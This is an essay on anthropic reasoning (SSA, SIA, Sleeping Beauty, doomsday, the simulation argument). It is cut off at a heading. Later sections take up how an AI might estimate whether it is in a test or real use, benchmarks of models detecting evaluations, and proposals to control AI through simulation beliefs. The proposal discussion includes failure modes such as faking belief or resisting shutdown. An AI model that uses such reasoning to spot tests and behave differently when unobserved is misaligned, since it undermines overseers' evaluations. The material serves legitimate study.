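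Thomas assumes only that people in ordinary situations should match their credences to known chances, and doesn't rely on SIA. SIA gives the same result because it favours each rate in proportion to the number of people with Jack's evidence you would expect if that rate were correct. SSA also gives this result if Earth is the only inhabited planet and both rates lead to the same future population.

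*Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that SSA produces a real anthropic shadow only if there are a great many inhabited planets and the reference class is limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. Everyone in that class has survived, so the factor of 281 disappears and only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher disaster rate remains. With a broader class, the doomsday argument applies instead, because a lower disaster rate leaves more people in the future.

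Commenters on a forum post by Rose (2024) about Thomas's paper calculated how much this matters in a small example. A planet has an annual extinction risk of either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal priors, and can last at most two years. In the second year, SSA and SIA both give a credence of about 36% in the higher risk. With two such planets, SIA still gives 36% and SSA gives 39%. A complete anthropic shadow would leave the credence at its prior of 50%.

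*Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a thought experiment in which you pick one of two guns at random for Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If you didn't count your survival as evidence, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. This is a strong practical reason to count survival as evidence.

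### Nuclear near misses

Thomas's example assumes that Jack knows how deadly eruptions are, but people disagree about how deadly nuclear crises are. *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes two common reactions to the Cold War. Some people see many near misses and conclude that humanity can't be trusted with dangerous technology. Others note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and conclude that humanity handles such technology well. The second group tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%.

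In a 2021 interview quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, Julia Galef told Toby Ord that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. But if there were enough near misses with those odds, it would be surprising that no war happened, which made her doubt her estimates.

Suppose there were ten near misses, and you think it equally likely that each had a 25% or a 1% chance of causing a war. The probability of getting through all ten without a war is about 5.6% if the chance was 25%, and 90% if it was 1%. Avoiding war was therefore about 16 times as likely under the lower figure, so your credence in the higher one should fall from 50% to about 6%. Armstrong argues more generally in *Anthropics made easy?* that survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe, so surviving is evidence that it was safe.

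SIA gives this answer even if a war would have killed everyone. SSA also gives it if humanity is alone and both views predict the same future population. If the view that the risk is higher predicts 200 billion humans in total and the view that it is lower predicts 200 trillion, SSA multiplies the odds of the higher risk by 1,000, and your credence in it rises to about 98%. If there are many inhabited planets and the reference class contains only people whose civilizations have survived similar crises, SSA leaves your credence at 50%. In reality, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could know it had happened, which further weakens the case for a shadow.

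An accident-free record may be too short to show that something is safe. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident. The juggler's survival is evidence of safety, but not enough to outweigh what we already know about the danger of chainsaws. Dynomight thinks that 62 years without nuclear war should lower our estimate of the annual risk only modestly. The arithmetic supports this, since 62 years without nuclear war are only about 3.5 times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as they are if it is 3%.

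### Living at the most important time

Some people think that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it survives this period. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, uses this belief to argue that we probably won't survive it.

Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference they could make to the value of human history. If we can affect whether humanity survives its most dangerous period, we are far more important than the people who come after it. Suppose 10 billion people live during that period, and the total number of humans will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion. Those 10 billion important people would be 10% of all humans if the smaller total is correct and 0.01% if the larger one is. Under SSA, finding that you are one of them favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which raises a 5% credence in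 the smaller total to about 98%.

This argument resembles the doomsday argument, with importance in place of birth rank. SIA cancels the doomsday argument, but Mogensen argues that it doesn't cancel this one, because your knowledge that "I am here now" already offsets SIA's factor of 1,000 in favour of the larger total. Exactly one person occupies your place and time on either hypothesis, so under SSA that knowledge alone favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. It also implies that you are not one of the later people who exist only on the larger total, so learning your birth rank adds nothing. But you can know that you are here now without knowing how important you are. Mogensen therefore treats your importance as further evidence, and says that using SIA against it as well would count SIA twice.

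This reasoning has a gap. If "I am here now" implies that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10% on both hypotheses, because Mogensen assumes that the same people are important either way. Learning that you are important therefore favours neither hypothesis, even though you couldn't infer it from your location.

The argument does work under SIA if the important period could have fallen anywhere in history. Suppose it was equally likely to cover any block of 10 billion births. The chance that it would include your birth was 1/10 on the smaller total and 1/10,000 on the larger. Exactly one person has your birth rank on either hypothesis, so SIA does not offset this evidence, and a 5% credence in the smaller total again rises to 98%. The argument therefore depends on whether we should have expected the important period to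 come early. We have some reason to expect this, since a species becomes able to destroy itself before it can settle other planets.

Mogensen's preferred solution is to doubt that we are important. Perhaps the world is so complicated that nothing we do has any predictable effect on humanity's survival. We could then live at a dangerous time without being more important than our descendants. He is unsure whether accepting this would make trying to reduce extinction risk less worthwhile.

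### What an AI forecaster would report

Suppose someone asks an AI how likely our civilization is to survive and spread through space, and the AI reasons from humanity's position. Let s be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to spread. If every hypothesis has to allow for the same small number of spreading civilizations, the number at our stage is proportional to 1/s. SIA therefore multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by 1/s, and the AI's credence that we will spread becomes

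1 / (average of 1/s),

where the average uses its credences on ordinary evidence. This is the harmonic mean of the possible values of s, and very small values have a large effect on it. For example, suppose the AI is 99% confident that s is 0.9 and gives the remaining 1% to a filter that only one civilization in a million passes.

| Basis of the forecast | Credence that we will spread |
|---|---|
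| Ordinary evidence alone | 89% |
| SSA, class of civilizations at our stage | 89% |
| SSA, class that includes vast numbers of descendants | about 0.01% |
| SIA | about 0.01% |

The SIA forecast depends heavily on the AI's 1% credence in such a severe filter. If ordinary evidence reduced that credence to one in a million, the forecast would be about 47%, and at one in a billion, about 90%. Evidence that no danger could stop almost every civilization therefore affects the forecast much more than whether s is 0.8 or 0.9.

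Other forecasts concern only Earth. Suppose astronomers give a newly discovered asteroid a 10% chance of hitting us and killing everyone. The number of people with our present evidence is the same whether or not it hits, so an AI that accepts SIA would report 10%. An AI that accepts SSA and includes future people in its reference class would also apply the doomsday argument. If that argument shifted the odds toward extinction by a factor of 1,000, the AI's forecast would rise to about 99%. It would think that we would probably survive only if the astronomers' odds against an impact were more than 1,000 to 1.

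## What an AI should believe about its own situation

An AI can have the same evidence about an asteroid as a human astronomer, but it has much less evidence about its own situation than the astronomer has about hers. One set of a language model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run thousands of conversations at once. An operator can pause any of these conversations, copy it, or restart it from an earlier point. Everything an instance of the model observes about its surroundings arrives as data, which somebody may have written for a test. An instance may therefore be unable to tell which of many runs it is, or whether its surroundings are real.

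### A test or the real thing

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times in a test that imitates ordinary use perfectly. The model also has either 1,000 or 1,000,000 real runs, and ordinary evidence makes the two numbers equally likely. If an instance knows all of this, how confident should it be that it is in a test?

If an AI knew the number of real runs, SSA and SIA would give the same credence that it is in a test. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 real runs, half of all runs are tests, so its credence should be 50%. With 1,000 tests and 1,000,000 real runs, its credence should be about 0.1%. SSA and SIA disagree only about how much weight to give each possible number of real runs.

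Under SSA, if the reference class contains just these runs, everyone in the class is in the instance's situation. The two possibilities stay at even odds, so the credence in being in a test is

1/2 × 1,000/2,000 + 1/2 × 1,000/1,001,000 ≈ 25%.

Under SIA, every run in either possible world gets the same credence. One world has 2,000 runs and the other has 1,001,000, and each includes 1,000 tests, so the credence is

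(1,000 + 1,000) / (2,000 + 1,001,000) ≈ 0.2%.

| What the instance knows about the real runs | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| There are 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| There are 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| There are 1,000 or 1,000,000, equally likely | 25% | 0.2% |

The 25% figure depends on excluding the model's other runs from the reference class. If the class also includes a billion runs that look quite different, and their number is the same under both hypotheses, SSA gives about 0.2% too.

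If the developer then tells the instance that it is in a test, its credence that there are only 1,000 real runs becomes 50% under SIA and 99.8% under SSA with the narrow class. Under SSA, the instance would infer from being in a test that few people will use the model, even though the developer was going to run the same 1,000 tests however many people used it. This is the same kind of inference as in the red jacket case, but the conclusion looks especially odd here.

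Real tests rarely imitate ordinary use perfectly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from evaluations (413 transcripts) or ordinary use (333). Given one of each, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the models were asked directly, Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would recognize unprompted.

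A score of this kind measures how well a model ranks transcripts. It doesn't supply a credence, which also depends on how common tests are. Even with a good clue, SSA and SIA can give very different credences. Suppose every test run in the example contains a phrase that appears in only 5% of real runs. Seeing the phrase multiplies the odds of being in a test by 20. Under SSA with all these runs in the reference class, the instance's credence rises from 25% to 87%, while under SIA it rises from 0.2% to about 4%.

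### Equal credence among duplicates

All these figures assume an even split among runs that share the same evidence. In 2004, Adam Elga tried to derive this principle of indifference from simpler claims. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, set out his derivation and argue that it is circular.

Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in states that neither could tell apart. Elga wants to show that the person who wakes should have a credence of 1/2 in being Al. He adds a coin toss with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication, and makes two claims about what the person should believe:

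1. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is. "Tails, and I am Al" is therefore nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".
2. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%. "Tails, and I am the duplicate" is therefore also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".

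So if the coin landed tails, he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Since the result of the toss is independent of who he is, he is also equally likely to be either one overall.

Elga defends the second claim with a variation in which only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers keep the duplicate in a coma, and if tails, they keep Al in one. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%.

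Azhar and colleagues reply that Al has lost one relevant piece of information and gained another. He no longer knows that he is Al, and he now knows that who he is depends on how the coin landed. Let a be his credence in being Al before he takes account of this connection. By Bayes' rule, his credence in heads should then be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This equals 10% only if a is 1/2. Someone who was 90% confident of being Al would end up, without inconsistency, with a credence of 50% in heads. Elga's second claim therefore holds only for someone who already divides their credence equally.

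In an email exchange that Azhar and colleagues describe, Elga answered that the second claim could serve as an undefended premise, and that the argument would not be circular if this premise was attractive in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree about the logic but don't find the premise attractive. The calculation supports them. The derivation can persuade someone who finds 10% obvious in the coma case and is unsure about the duplicates, but no one else has to accept it. Brian Weatherson had raised a different objection, that the person may have no basis for any precise credence about who he is and should perhaps use a range. An AI that followed this advice would have to replace the percentages in the table with ranges.

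Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour one possibility. This seems right for identical runs of a program, because any reason a run had for thinking it was real would be equally available to the test runs. Accuracy also supports equal credence. If 1,000 test runs and 1,000 real ones all report the same credence in being in a test, a report of 50% gives the smallest average squared error. But that average gives every run equal weight, so someone who doubts equal credence can also doubt that the average is the right measure.

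### The simulation argument

Humans may face a version of the AI's question. Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of three claims is true: civilizations like ours almost never reach technological maturity, mature civilizations almost never run many simulations of people like their ancestors, and we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the third claim a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a figure.

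The third possibility relies on what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing about your own experiences suggests whether you are one of them. Then your credence that you live in a simulation should be x. A common objection is that we might be an early generation, living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom replies that none of these observers can tell which generation they belong to, and if they all guess that they are early, almost all of them will be wrong.

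The principle goes further than Elga's, because it covers people whose experiences differ from yours. Carlsmith breaks it into two steps. First, if you knew only that you belonged to a certain group and that a fraction x of the group was simulated, your credence in being simulated should be x. Second, the rest of your evidence shouldn't change that credence. When both steps hold for a group, you can't be confident both that nearly everyone in it is simulated and that you are not. For example, your credence that you are an unsimulated person in a world where the group has 999,999 simulated members for each unsimulated one can be at most one in a million.

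Carlsmith supports the second step with a thought experiment. You are in a white laboratory room. Unless you are already a simulation, you are about to press a button that will create a billion simulations of people with exactly your present experiences. It would be rash to feel sure that you are the original. Now suppose the scanner used to make the simulations has a small fault and can't copy the random specks of light in your visual field, so each simulated person sees a different pattern. On your way to the button, you find a note saying that someone has fixed the scanner. He doubts that the note should make much difference to your confidence. This is persuasive, because no pattern of specks is more typical of originals than of simulations.

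Carlsmith's version also avoids some trouble with Bostrom's premises about how much computing power an advanced civilization would have. If we are in a simulation, we may be unable to learn anything from our physics about the computers that run it. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third possibility is true anyway, and if we aren't, we can take the evidence at face value. That protects the claim that at least one of the three possibilities is true, but it doesn't show how to divide credence among them. Carlsmith also considers the objection that it is arbitrary to doubt that the stars are real while trusting our estimates of a planet-sized computer's power, since we have at least as much evidence for the stars. His version needs no claim about computing power and only rules out certain combinations of beliefs.

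In another of Carlsmith's cases, a government announces that every simulated person will have a small tag in their field of vision saying that they are simulated. You see no tag. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much this should reassure you, because people in an untagged simulation might hear the same announcement. A developer might similarly write in a model's instructions that every test carries a label. An instance that sees no label can rely on its absence only if it has reason to think that no unlabelled test contains the same statement.

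SSA and SIA both allow the indifference step, but they give different probabilities that the world contains many simulations. Suppose that on ordinary evidence you are 99% confident that there will never be advanced civilizations or simulations, and you give the remaining 1% to a future with a billion simulated people like us for each unsimulated one. Suppose also that the advanced civilization in that future has 1,000 citizens of its own for every person it simulates, and that those citizens' lives look nothing like ours.

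| Rule | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|
| SIA | all but one in ten million |
| SSA, class of people with experiences like ours | 1% |
| SSA, class that includes the advanced citizens | 0.001% |

The last row reflects a point Carlsmith makes about SSA. If most people in an advanced civilization are its ordinary citizens, finding that you are not one of them is evidence against the existence of such civilizations.

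Teruji Thomas has argued, without assuming SIA, that we are almost certainly simulated. If you assume you are not simulated, it seems reasonable to keep odds of 99 to 1 against a future full of simulations. But if that future is real, you are a billion times as likely to be simulated as not. Overall, then, you are ten million times as likely to be simulated as not. Carlsmith replies that you could instead give up the 99 to 1 odds that were conditional on not being simulated. You would keep an overall credence of 99% in a world without simulations and give nearly all of the remaining 1% to being simulated.

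The table shows that this is the dispute between SIA and SSA in another form. SIA keeps Thomas's odds of 99 to 1 because both worlds have the same number of unsimulated people. SSA with the narrower class gives the distribution that Carlsmith proposes as an alternative. This is awkward for Carlsmith, who prefers SIA. Under SIA, you end up nearly certain that you are simulated unless your initial credence in a future with this many simulations is around one in a billion or less. He is also cautious about applying SIA here because it would give the most weight to strange worlds in which someone is obsessed with simulating this exact moment of your life, and to infinite worlds, which it can't compare.

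### Acting on the belief that one is simulated

An AI that thought it might be in a simulation could try to please whoever was running it. Bostrom called this possibility "anthropic capture" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is most plausible for an AI with goals that are easy to satisfy. Such an AI would gain little by seizing power in the real world, and if it were in a simulation, it might lose everything it wanted by trying.

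Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes building on this idea by training AI systems in a worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, our universe is a simulation whose purpose is to train human minds for work outside it, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds. Whoever runs the simulation sees everything, and would shut it down, along with the AI, if free and varied human lives stopped providing useful training data. An AI that believed this would have three reasons to protect people: doing so would serve the world's purpose, its own survival would depend on it, and it could not deceive the observer.

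Habdank expresses the deterrent as an inequality. Let p be the AI's credence in the worldview, q the chance that a harmful plan would lead to intervention or shutdown if the worldview is true, L the value the AI places on the simulation's continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is irrational if

p × q × L > G.

For example, if p is 1% and q is 10%, the AI must value the simulation's continuation more than 1,000 times as much as the gain.

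The proposal is untested, and Habdank lists many ways it could fail. An AI might profess the worldview without holding it, or abandon it after further thought. It might resist being turned off because it believed its work was useful to the simulation, or decide that suffering was good training for people. Someone could also manipulate the AI by pretending to speak for the simulators. Habdank suggests comparing models trained in the worldview with models trained in an equally elaborate but irrelevant cosmology, and with models given the same commitments as plain rules.

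A deeper problem is that p is the credence in one particular story about the simulators. SIA might make an AI nearly certain that it was simulated, but it would weight each kind of simulator by how many runs in the AI's situation that simulator would create, whether or not it cared about humans. Habdank says that the worldview puts humanity at the centre because this would make an AI safer, not because the evidence points that way. If the AI gave 1% to this story and 1% to simulators who would reward the opposite behaviour just as strongly, the two incentives would cancel. Habdank also requires developers to tell the AI that they constructed the worldview and that its central premise is an open question. This avoids deceiving the AI, but it gives the AI little reason to have a high p.

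Some AI researchers have suggested the cruder method of moving an AI through increasingly large simulations, so that it can never be sure it has reached the real world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a very capable AI would not be fooled. Unlike a small simulated environment, the real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow, and that response would be very hard to fake. These clues would expose a simulation built by an AI company, but not necessarily one built by beings with far greater resources. For that case, If Anyone Builds It gives the same objection as above, that nothing suggests such beings would care how an AI treats humans.

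### Weights, conversations, steps and copies

In the test-or-real example, each run counts as one observer. For software, one could instead count sets of weights, individual processing steps or physical copies of a computation.

An AI can't answer "Am I in a test?" by counting sets of weights. If one set of weights is running 1,000 tests and 1,000 real conversations, the weights are in both situations, so "I am in a test" isn't simply true or false of them. The uncertainty arises for something that has one body of evidence, such as a conversation or a moment within it. This holds even though an AI may have good reasons to use "I" for its weights, for a character that appears in many conversations, or for a whole family of models.

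Language models produce text one small piece at a time, using a separate processing step for each. Suppose there are 1,000 tests of 10 steps each and 1,000 real conversations of 1,000 steps each. Tests make up about 1% of all steps. But an instance that can read the conversation so far knows which step it has reached. At step 5, it could be in any of the 2,000 conversations, so its credence in being in a test should be 50%. At step 11, it can be sure that it is not in a test. Within a single world, counting steps and counting conversations therefore give the same answer unless the instance doesn't know which step it has reached.

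Copying makes it harder to decide what to count. Suppose a tester takes the opening of one real conversation and continues it 99 times. When the opening ends, 100 runs have the same evidence and 99 of them are tests, so an instance should be 99% confident that it is in a test. But operators can save work by processing a shared opening once and reusing the stored result. There would then be only one computation during the opening, shared by all 100 conversations, and it is unclear whether to count it once or 100 times.

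A thought experiment about hardware shows that the difficulty is more general. Suppose a computer's wires and components are all twice as thick as they need to be, and an engineer slides an insulating sheet through the middle of every part, leaving two thinner computers that run the same calculation side by side. Now suppose the engineer inserts the sheet only if a fair coin lands tails. Under SIA, an instance should have a credence of 2/3 in tails if it counts physical copies, and 1/2 if it counts distinct calculations. If the sheet has holes, so that the halves still touch in a thousand places, there may be no fact about whether there is one computer or two.

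One could say that the thick computer already counted double before the engineer split it. An instance should then expect to be running on bulky hardware. Weighting observers by simplicity could have a similar effect, if the shortest description that locates an observer depended on physical size. The choice also matters in practice. If an operator runs each of 1,000 tests on two machines to guard against faults, and each of 1,000 real conversations on one, counting physical copies raises an instance's credence that it is in a test from 1/2 to 2/3.

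Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) avoids the question of how to count exact copies, but it can differ sharply from SIA when applied to software, because software is easy to duplicate exactly. In the test-or-real example, someone is certain to have the instance's evidence whether there are 1,000 or 1,000,000 real runs. FNC therefore leaves the two numbers equally likely, while SIA makes the larger about 500 times as likely as the smaller.

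### How a language model answers

The evidence about how language models handle these puzzles is anecdotal. *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, a 2026 blog post, describes a session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The user first asked for the model's credence that the conversation was part of an evaluation, and the model settled on 35%. It treated the question itself as the strongest sign of a test, and the user's email address and saved notes about past work as signs of ordinary use.

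For three variations in the next prompt, the model gave 65% if the user had an Anthropic email address, 55% if there were no saved notes, and 10% if the question had come after 20 turns of debugging. The prompt also introduced SIA, with the statement that evaluations would far outnumber ordinary conversations of this kind if instances were counted. The model calculated a "naive" SIA figure of 99.9%. It then counted only prompts with a similarly detailed personal history, which lowered the figure to 45–55%, and it raised its own answer from 35% to 45%.

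This was one session with one model, and the prompt supplied both the argument and the direction in which to revise. The model guessed the numbers of evaluations and ordinary conversations. The exchange also doesn't test whether the model follows SIA, because once it had settled on a single estimate of how many instances of each kind there were, SSA over those instances would have given the same answer. SIA already counts only observers in the same epistemic situation, so the model was wrong to think that counting only prompts with a similar history was a correction to SIA.

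A more informative test would leave the number of runs uncertain, as in the example with 1,000 tests, where the rules give 25% and 0.2%. It would use many wordings and numbers, since the standard puzzles and their usual answers are probably in models' training data. A model that answered 1/3 for heads in the Sleeping Beauty problem but 25% here might be repeating familiar answers instead of applying one rule to both.

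## Arguments for choosing between the assumptions

Judgments about particular cases give reasons against both assumptions, such as the presumptuous philosopher against SIA and the boulder that seems to swerve to save a puppy against SSA. To choose one rule for every case, several philosophers have therefore argued from general requirements on belief. They ask whether a rule's credences change consistently as evidence arrives, match known chances, and lead to good bets and accurate beliefs.

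### An extra waking

In 2002, Cian Dorr defended a credence of 1/3 in heads for Sleeping Beauty by adding a waking to her experiment and then letting her rule it out. Frank Arntzenius published a related series of cases in 2003. In Dorr's version, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and erase her memory of Monday in between. If the coin landed heads, a bell rings an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. The argument has three steps:

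1. When she wakes, Beauty should give a credence of 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday.
2. If an hour passes and no bell rings, she should rule out heads and Tuesday and rescale the rest. Each of the three remaining combinations gets 1/3, so her credence in heads is 1/3.
3. In the original experiment, nobody wakes Beauty on Tuesday after heads. She is in the same position as a Beauty who has heard no bell, so her credence in heads should also be 1/3.

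SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 in both versions, so its supporters can accept every step. Someone who accepts SSA and takes all the wakings in the experiment as the reference class has to reject step 3. In the version with the bell, a silent hour fits half of the heads wakings and all of the tails wakings, which gives 1/3. Without the extra waking, Beauty's evidence fits every waking on either result, which gives 1/2. Her credence in heads therefore depends on whether the experiment includes a waking that she knows she isn't having.

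This looks worse as the wait gets shorter. If SSA counts wakings, her credence in heads after the silence is still 1/3 when the wait is only one second, but it jumps to 1/2 if the researchers don't wake her on Tuesday after heads. Counting observer-moments removes the jump but has another odd result. Suppose every waking lasts an hour except the one on Tuesday after heads, which ends when the bell rings after six minutes. Heads then contains 1.1 hours of waking and tails contains two. Once the six minutes have passed in silence, Beauty's credence in heads is about 48%, which is close to 1/2. But during the six minutes it is about 65%, because one of the heads wakings is short.

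Double-halfers instead reject step 2 and hold that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Learning that it is Monday rules out only tails possibilities, yet on their view it doesn't make her more confident of heads, so they give up Bayes' rule for evidence about one's own position.

The argument from the extra waking is strong, but it evidently did not persuade Dorr and Arntzenius, who know it well, to accept SIA. In their joint work on cosmology, they defend a version of SSA because they find it absurd to be as confident as SIA implies that life is common.

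### Killing people and never creating them

Carlsmith makes a similar argument with a pair of cases. In the first, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. An hour later, he kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails. He then rings a bell to signal that he has finished, and you hear it. In the second, God creates only the people who would have survived: one person in red on heads, or nine in blue on tails. How confident should you be, in each case, that your jacket is red?

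SIA gives heads a 10% probability in both cases, because there is one person you might be if the coin landed heads and nine if it landed tails. SSA gives heads 10% if God kills people and 50% if he never creates them. If he kills them, you are one of ten people whichever way the coin landed, and nine of the ten wear blue. Everyone had the same 50% chance of dying, so surviving is no evidence about your jacket's color. You are still 90% likely to be wearing blue, and people in blue survive only on tails. If he creates only the people who would have survived, everyone in the reference class is in your situation on either result, so being in that situation is no evidence about the coin.

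The argument relies on the premise that a survivor's credence shouldn't depend on whether the missing people died or never lived. A supporter of SSA can reject this premise, because the people who died were observers and, for all you knew, you could have been one of them. But it is difficult to say when this starts to matter. God might kill people after an hour, after a second, or just before they first become conscious, and it is hard to believe that a survivor's credence about a jacket should depend on which he did.

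Counting observer-moments brings the two cases closer together and largely removes SSA's odd dependence on the dead, but it introduces a small doomsday argument. Suppose the survivors live for another 1,000 hours, so that heads contains 1,010 hours of life in total and tails contains 9,010. After the bell, SSA gives a credence of about 50% in red, almost as if the dead had never lived. But before the killing, it gives a credence of about 90% in heads, because heads leaves fewer hours of life to come.

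Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, also argues against the view that your existence is no evidence about how many people exist. In the paper's example, there are an enormous number of eggs, and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. You have hatched. If everyone had spent a few seconds inside the egg thinking about their prospects, you would have known that your egg was much more likely to hatch if they all did, and hatching would plainly be evidence that they all did. Adelstein argues that a few seconds of thought before hatching can't make the difference between strong evidence and none.

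An opponent can reply that those few seconds do make the difference, because they mean there was somebody who might have failed to hatch. This is consistent, but it gives great weight to a very brief experience. The egg example also assumes, as SIA must, that a particular egg was yours whether or not it hatched. Nothing in ordinary biology corresponds to an egg for every person who might have existed.

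### Coins that nobody has tossed yet

A different kind of argument starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that you should normally match your credence to a known chance. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, revises the principle and uses the revised version to derive an answer to both Sleeping Beauty and the doomsday argument.

The revision deals with names and with words such as "I" and "here". Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she uses the name "Topper" for whichever side will come up. She is certain that Topper will come up. But Topper is either heads or tails, and each has a chance of only 1/2. One could restrict the principle to claims and evidence that contain no such words, but then it would never apply, because everyone has some evidence like "I am sitting". Thomas therefore allows evidence about your own position, provided that it picks out exactly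 one position in each world that the rest of your evidence leaves open. If H and E contain no names or words like "I", and f gives the chances, then

Cr(H | E & "I am G" & the chances are f) = f(H | E).

Cr stands for your credences before you take any evidence into account, and "I am G" is the evidence that fixes your position.

Beauty's evidence leaves three positions open when she wakes: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, one position would remain for each result of the toss, so the principle would require a credence of 1/2 in heads. Heads and Monday must therefore already be as likely as tails and Monday. If she learned instead that it was either heads and Monday or tails and Tuesday, one position would again remain for each result, so those two must also be equally likely. All three positions are therefore equally likely, and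 her credence in heads is 1/3.

This derivation does not assume that Beauty should divide her credence evenly between Monday and Tuesday, so it avoids Weatherson's complaint in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles of indifference confuse uncertainty with risk. But it uses the same kind of step as Elga's coma case, and someone who already thinks Monday is more likely than Tuesday if the coin landed tails can refuse to apply the chance of 1/2 at that step.

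The doomsday argument fails for the same reason. Suppose humanity is equally likely to end after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Exactly one person has that birth rank in either case, so your credence in the early end should be 1/2. This means that before you learned your rank, you should have favoured the late end by a million to one. Thomas finds this tolerable, because ordinary expectations are a poor guide to the strange position of someone who has no idea of their place in history.

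SSA's supporters have to deny, as Lewis did, that Beauty's credence in heads should match the coin's chance of heads when she learns that it is Monday. He gave heads a credence of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after she learns the day, and held that her credence should not match the chance once she has the evidence "it is Monday". This is hard to accept, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Beauty would then know that the coin was fair and had not been tossed, and still be 2/3 confident of heads. If tails meant a million wakings instead of two, learning that it was Monday would make her a million to one confident of heads. Lewis accepts that her credence should be 1/2 on Sunday, when she also knows that the toss lies ahead, so he needs a reason to treat Monday differently.

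Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, prove a more general result about credences that take no evidence into account, not even the evidence that you exist. They consider three requirements:

1. The two results of a fair toss get equal credence.
2. They still get equal credence on the supposition that you live at a particular time before the toss.
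3. Every position that someone might occupy gets some credence.

Anyone who meets all three requirements must treat "I exist" as different evidence from "somebody exists", and "I have this experience" as different evidence from "somebody has this experience". SSA treats the two claims about existence alike, and compartmentalized conditionalization does the same with the two claims about experience. SIA distinguishes both pairs and can meet all three requirements.

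It does so by giving some credence to the possibility that you don't exist. For Beauty, heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday each start with credence 1/4, and the last 1/4 goes to a world where the coin lands heads and you don't exist. Finding that you exist rules that world out and leaves 1/3 for each of the others. But the model works only if there is a largest possible population. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that the probability that you exist can't keep growing in proportion to the number of observers, because it would pass 1. Without a limit on population, a supporter of SIA can match the chance of a future toss only by favouring populous worlds more than their chances justify before any evidence comes in.

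Some supporters of SSA told Dogramaci and colleagues that SSA still comes close to matching future chances in realistic cases. Suppose Beauty's moment on Sunday is also in her reference class and nobody else exists. She then has two moments on heads and three on tails, so under SSA her credence in heads on Sunday is 3/5. If we add a billion unrelated observers whichever way the coin lands, it falls to almost exactly 1/2. This is a fair point about Sunday, but Bostrom pointed out that such observers also move her credence in heads on waking towards 1/3, so SSA comes close to the chances here because its answers approach those of SIA.

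SIA has a related problem. On Sunday, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads and knows that on Monday morning it will be 1/3, and it seems odd for her not to adopt the later figure at once. A common explanation is that she will have lost track of the day by then. *Replies to commentators* tests this by having her arrive at the laboratory unsure whether it is Saturday or Sunday, so that she has no knowledge of the day to lose. Thomas's principle suggests a better explanation, that the number of positions her evidence picks out matters, whether or not she knows the date. When she arrives, her evidence picks out one position for each result of the toss, and when she wakes, it picks out one on heads and two on tails.

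Thomas presents the result as an improvement on SIA because it follows from a principle about chance and doesn't require imagining that the people who exist were picked at random from a stock of possible people. But it agrees with SIA where the chances are known. In general, your credence that you are F, given that you are G, should be the expected number of people who are both F and G, divided by the expected number who are G. In Beauty's case, the expected number of heads wakings is 0.5 and the expected total number of wakings is 1.5, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

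The principle also leads to something like the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people who would live if humanity ended late consist of a million distant groups, each an exact copy of the 100 billion who would live if it ended early. Then, if humanity ends late, you can't determine from your evidence which group you are in, and you should favour the late outcome by a million to one although its chance is 1/2. Thomas accepts this. The principle does not directly cover a choice between two theories of physics, because neither theory has a known chance of being true.

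### Does every alternative lead to doomsday?

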